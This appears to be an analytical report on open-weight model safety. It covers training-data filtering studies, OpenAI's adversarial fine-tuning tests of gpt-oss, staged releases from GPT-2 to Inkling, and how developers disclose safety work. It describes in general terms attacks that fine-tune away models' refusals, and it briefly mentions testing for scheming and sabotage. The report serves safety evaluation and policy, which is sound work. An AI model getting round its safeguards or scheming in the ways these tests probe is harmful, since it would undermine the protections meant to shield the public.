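Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. EleutherAI tested models from the SafeLM project and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. It suggests that a model can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without knowing any precise facts, and can pick up such behaviour from almost any text. Detailed scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, so removing those documents makes a difference. This hypothesis rests on a handful of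 studies with different models and filters.

The amount of data removed also matters. Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, conclude that the effects of filtering last when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it covers only a niche topic. They also cite a test that found the filtering in gpt-oss ineffective. Developers rarely report how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the topic or the filter caused such a failure.

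Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than dangerous biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Larkdesk has no use for virology, but it would notice if its model couldn't help fix a security hole in the shops' website. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question. O'Brien writes that the Chinese developer Moonshot says it filtered the training data for a new Kimi model to limit hacking, but O'Brien considers the results on Moonshot's own tests weak.

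Some developers might hesitate to filter because they want to sell vetted customers the capabilities that filtering removes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method that adds a small module to the network for each sensitive topic and directs most of what the model learns about that topic into the module. Deleting a module leaves a model much like one trained on filtered data. A developer could publish the weights without the modules and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers.

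Roland and colleagues tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A single training run gave them five versions of the model for a fifth of the computing that five filtered models would need. The modular models resisted an attack about as well as filtered ones, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many as EleutherAI's attack used. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text such as cybersecurity papers, which is different from measuring whether they could break into a computer.

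### Whether filtering works on larger models

A more capable model might work out what the filter removed. A reader argued to O'Brien that a model that knows enough general physics and chemistry could rebuild the dangerous knowledge, so the only sure remedy would be to remove the useful science as well. Casper and colleagues also ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from harmless data.

Three studies from 2026 found that filtering makes a bigger difference as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect as a slowdown:

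slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

Removing whole documents slowed the largest tested model's learning of medicine about 30-fold, while removing only the medical tokens slowed it more than 7,000-fold. The model trained without those tokens scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. EleutherAI removed whole documents, so its method may be far from the best available.

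Rathi and Radford also found that models trained this way learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This goes against the suggestion from SafeLM's developers that a model has to know about harm to refuse harmful requests, at least where the harm depends on technical knowledge.

Roland and colleagues saw the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widen as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues saw the same pattern in protein models. But the risk depends on what the filtered model can do, and that still increased with size in one of Maiwald's tests, which measured how well models predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, the filtered score rose by 0.071 and the unfiltered score by 0.196.

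None of the three studies used a model larger than EleutherAI's, which is far smaller than gpt-oss-120b. They also didn't test the objection that a model could reconstruct the missing knowledge through long reasoning. The trend is encouraging for developers of small models, but it doesn't show what would happen with frontier models.

### An example for other developers

EleutherAI wanted to change what developers disclose as well as what they filter. Its paper lists several companies that had mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, and says none gave precise details of what they removed and how much, how they removed it, or what effect this had. Stella Biderman, one of the paper's authors, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive", which she put down to competition and worries about copyright.

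*Deep Ignorance* is an example of fuller disclosure. EleutherAI published the filtering code, the original training data, the tests and 18 models, many with copies saved during training. It held back the filtered dataset as a precaution. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. A company that trains large models can easily afford that, so cost is not a good reason for failing to copy the method.

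Rathi and Radford name Deep Ignorance among the studies closest to their own and follow its general approach. Maiwald's team set out to test whether its findings hold for protein models. EleutherAI now also runs a programme with the research organisation FAR.AI on pretraining safety for open-weight models.

Data filtering also has support in policy documents. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls careful selection and filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release" and lists shared filters for weapons-related text as a research priority. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of that document and a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, so the endorsement is not fully independent.

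Filtering is already common for biology models. The developers of two open ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out data on many viruses. Both models came out before *Deep Ignorance*, so their developers can't have got the idea from it. O'Brien thinks developers of open language models are only beginning to invest in filtering.

Because EleutherAI's models are matched, their download counts may show whether builders prefer filtered or unfiltered ones. EleutherAI's collection on Hugging Face shows 407 downloads for the unfiltered model, apparently per month, compared with 161 for the strong filter and 94 for the weak filter. An untrained version with random weights has 67, and several others have between 65 and 82, so roughly that many of each model's downloads may come from automated software or from people who download the whole set. Excluding those downloads would make the unfiltered model's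 lead proportionally larger. The unfiltered model's card gives a lower figure of 225 downloads in a month.

These numbers are weak evidence of what builders want. The models are for research, and anyone studying a filtered version also needs the unfiltered one for comparison. According to the model card, the models don't follow instructions, often repeat themselves and work only in English, so Larkdesk couldn't use any of them without a lot more training. Derivatives can't settle the question either, because the unfiltered model's entry lists the model as its own base, so Hugging Face can't build its model tree.

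In a fairer test, a developer would release two finished chat models of competitive quality, identical except for the filter, and count what people build on each. If ordinary builders chose the filtered model about as often as the other, developers could no longer say that filtering drives users away.

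## gpt-oss and whether other developers copied its safety tests

OpenAI has twice released an open-weight language model in a way it hoped other developers would copy. In 2019 it published GPT-2 in stages, and in 2025 it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish it. Several groups copied the staged release within months, but none of the ten most popular developers reported a staged release in 2025. Thinking Machines has since run a version of the gpt-oss test and credited OpenAI, though it also had other reasons for running it.

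### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, abuse and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the decision as an experiment and acknowledges that it may be wrong. OpenAI hoped the decision would serve as a case study. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but expected the delay to give people time to discuss the risks.

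OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied how it might be misused. One group fine-tuned it on extremist writing and showed that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. This was an early, smaller version of the tests that OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss. By the time it released the full model, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of real misuse.

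Other groups followed the example at first. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that Hugging Face had explicitly adopted a similar approach, as had a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model, noting that this matched the size of the public versions of GPT-2 and the Washington team's model. OpenAI wanted its experiment to succeed, but anyone could check its account because the organisations were named and their decisions were public. More than five groups had also rebuilt GPT-2, so the largest version stayed private partly because they didn't release theirs either.

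That restraint ended between August and November, when other developers released larger models. OpenAI finished its own staged release to give the field a complete example. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), some researchers still recommended staged release years later. Stability AI tried it in 2022 by offering Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

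### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. It had filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the pretraining data using filters it had built for GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets by about half.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the cut made a difference. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. After the team trained away both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The earlier remark that filtering in gpt-oss was ineffective is based on this test. But halving some datasets is much milder than removing every flagged document, as EleutherAI did for *Deep Ignorance*, so the result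 is only weak evidence against thorough filtering.

The main experiment tested what an attacker could do with the weights. Developers of open-weight models had usually measured how often the released model refused harmful requests, but Wallace and colleagues objected that an attacker can change the model before using it. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, access to specialist data and at least a million dollars of computing, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch.

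The team then trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, as an attacker might. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for certain answers. Refusals fell to almost zero while general ability stayed about the same. The team also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI has not released any of these models.

The comparison included o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The biology version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests and generally a little above the open models. On most tests, at least one open model already came close to the ordinary gpt-oss. The hacking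 version barely improved and failed every simulated network attack unless the team gave it hints. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early.

OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and gave it a web browser, which most of the rivals lacked. Treating the rivals the same way would probably have narrowed the gap between them and gpt-oss, which supports the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk. The tests may still have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools were simple, and that training on the documents that had been filtered out might have raised the scores further. EleutherAI's attack on its own models came closer to testing the effect of restoring filtered material.

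Three outside reviewers (the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent, and listed the three urgent ones it had not adopted. This is a useful model for other developers reporting outside criticism.

OpenAI clearly hoped to influence other developers. In its launch post, it called the method a step towards "new safety standards for open-weight models", and Wallace and colleagues offered the paper as guidance for other groups planning a release. But they described the training only in general terms, to avoid helping attackers, and used OpenAI's internal software. A developer that wanted to repeat the test would have to work out much of it alone, so the test is far harder to copy than BLOOM's licence.

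### What developers reported in 2025

The table breaks down Casper and colleagues' count by developer, showing how much each of the ten wrote about three practices. A dash means no mention. The last row uses the same categories for what Thinking Machines published in 2026.

| Model | Developer | Choosing data for safety | Tests under tampering | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Section | – | – |
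| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Separate paper | – |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | Paragraph | – | – |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | – | – |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | – | – |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | – | – | – |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | – | – | – |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | – | – | – |
| LLaDA 8B | GSAI-ML | – | – | – |
| Inkling family (2026) | Thinking Machines | 1–3 sentences | Paragraph | Section |

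Six developers mentioned choosing data for safety, but some of them meant data for later training rather than pretraining. Only OpenAI reported tests under tampering. No developer reported a staged release, not even OpenAI, which had promoted the practice six years earlier.

A developer marked with a dash may have run tests without writing them up, perhaps because the results were embarrassing or might have helped attackers. The table also measures how much developers wrote, not how good their work was. But other developers can't follow the example of a test they don't know about, and developers who expected criticism for not reporting tests would have a reason to report any they ran.

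DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and Qwen3 in April, so their developers couldn't have copied the safety tests that OpenAI published for gpt-oss in August.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

Casper and colleagues left out separate filter models, which several of the same developers publish. Later in 2025 OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe, with the same permissive licence, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*. The developer using them writes the rules, so Larkdesk could allow questions about chemicals that kill bedbugs and block questions about poisoning people, without retraining its chatbot.

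These gpt-oss derivatives, built solely for safety, show that open weights can help defenders as well as attackers. But OpenAI made them, so they aren't evidence that outside developers carried gpt-oss's safety forward. OpenAI also wasn't setting a new example, since IBM and Nvidia had published filter tools before gpt-oss came out.

### Inkling and other models in 2026

Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first open-weight model, on 15 July 2026. The company tested it internally and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous help with weapons or hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.

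Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. It found that they gave no help that existing open-weight models couldn't already give. Its account of the release contains the kind of written evidence needed to show influence, because the company credits OpenAI with the framework for testing safety under fine-tuning and cites Wallace's paper.

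Thinking Machines copied only part of OpenAI's test. OpenAI removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be better at biology and hacking, while Thinking Machines describes only training its models to comply. Leaving out the extra training may have made little difference in biology, where OpenAI's gains came mostly from removing refusals and adding a web browser. But OpenAI published a full paper, while Thinking Machines published a short summary of the result, without the scores. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) is just as brief, although it recommends that builders add a filter such as Llama Guard.

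Thinking Machines has also revived staged release. On 5 November 2026 it offered its next model, Inkling 2 Small, only through its own service, where it could monitor use and withdraw access. It planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside testers had finished (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). A week is much shorter than GPT-2's nine months and gives outsiders little time to discover unexpected misuse, but it still lets the company cancel the release of the weights if the testers find something serious.

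There is less evidence about other developers. DeepSeek promised to test models without its service's guardrails, which is a smaller step than training the models to stop refusing. The count by Casper and colleagues ended in October 2025, so it doesn't cover Gemma 4 or the latest Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Nemotron models. Repeating the count for those models would be the most direct way to check whether tests of tampered models have spread beyond one developer that admired OpenAI's work.

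Refusal scores can't fill that gap. The Inkling card lists results for several rivals on FORTRESS, a set of adversarial requests. Inkling scored 78%, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra almost the same, GLM 5.2 71%, Kimi K2.6 66% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36%. All of them scored above 98% on another safety test, StrongREJECT, so DeepSeek's model looks much less safe than the others on one test and equally safe on the other. Both tests also measure the model as released, which Wallace and colleagues objected to.

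The same card offers a little evidence about how safety behavior passes between developers' models. Thinking Machines used text generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Kimi K2.5 scored only 54% on FORTRESS, so Inkling doesn't seem to have simply inherited its safety behavior.

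### Why a developer might run these tests

OpenAI's example is one explanation for Inkling's tests, and Thinking Machines itself gives it. Shared staff could also explain them. The company's founder, Mira Murati, was previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, so employees could have brought the idea from OpenAI even if it had never released gpt-oss. A similar test by Alibaba or Z.ai would be stronger evidence that the release itself had persuaded another developer.

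Regulation could also explain it. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of models above its systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) puts the model's pretraining at 45 trillion tokens. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, so the formula used earlier for Apertus gives

C ≈ 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

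Inkling is therefore probably just over the threshold. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train gpt-oss-120b, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations at typical efficiency, which is well under the threshold. So OpenAI probably did more than the law required, while Thinking Machines may have needed to do some adversarial testing to sell its model in Europe. The Act doesn't specifically require fine-tuning attacks, so OpenAI's example could still have influenced which test Thinking Machines chose.

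Models also became more dangerous between the two releases. In explaining its approach, Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws and written working attacks. A developer preparing an open-weight release that summer would have had good reason to test for hacking ability even without gpt-oss. These explanations can all be partly true, and one developer's decision isn't enough to show how much each mattered.

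If most other developers still don't run such tests, the obvious reason is cost, since OpenAI's version needed specialist data, outside experts and a large computing budget. Casper and colleagues add that private companies have little incentive to invest in safeguards for open-weight models, and that nobody has agreed on a standard procedure. Builders don't seem to demand the tests either, since they choose models mostly by capability and size.

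Cost is a weak reason to skip the first half of the test, since hobbyists routinely remove refusals from open models, including gpt-oss. A developer could do the same before release and run its existing danger tests on the result. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's fine-tuning service for work on the safety of open-weight models. Outsiders can also test a model after its release, but by then its developer can't take it back.

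### Whether comparing models lets the risk climb

Both companies justified their releases partly by comparison. If an equally dangerous model is already available for download, they argued, one more adds little risk. The objection is that many small additions can make a large one. Suppose B₀ is the score of the most dangerous open-weight model today, and developers accept any new model that exceeds the current leader by no more than δ. After n releases the highest score could be as much as

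Bₙ = B₀ + n × δ

If the leader scores 50, developers ignore increases of up to two points, and serious danger begins at 70, then ten releases could reach that level, even though each developer could truthfully say its own model had changed very little.

When OpenAI began testing gpt-oss, it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI added them to the comparison and cited their ability as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. SecureBio had finished its own tests too early to include either model, and in those tests the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat DeepSeek's model by roughly three to five points. OpenAI might have released gpt-oss anyway, but its rivals' releases made the decision easier to defend.

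Imprecise tests make the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their scores have margins of error several points wide, so a real increase of two or three points can go undetected. The baseline for comparison can also rise quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the new model a score of 31 on a general ability index, 18 points more than Inkling-Small, which Thinking Machines had released less than four months earlier. Once its weights are public, it would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. General ability isn't the same as dangerous ability, but developers of later models will be able to compare their models with a much stronger one.

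Developers reply that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally capable one, and that defenders already have to prepare for models at that level. This is a good argument for any single release, but it doesn't address the objection, which is about what happens when every developer reasons the same way.

The better reply is to add a fixed limit. Wallace and colleagues accept the objection and say developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually reach a dangerous level. OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss, which stayed below the company's High level even after fine-tuning. Thinking Machines calls a favourable comparison "important but not sufficient" and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

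Safety tests should measure ease of use separately, because models with equal scores can differ greatly in how accessible they are. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes even when compressed. If both had the same dangerous ability, far more people could use it through gpt-oss.

Thinking Machines has promised a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping a release, but it had not set out those conditions when it explained its decision on Inkling. The red lines in DeepSeek's new policy will matter most if a rival crosses them first, because comparing its own model with the strongest downloadable one would then allow DeepSeek to cross them too.
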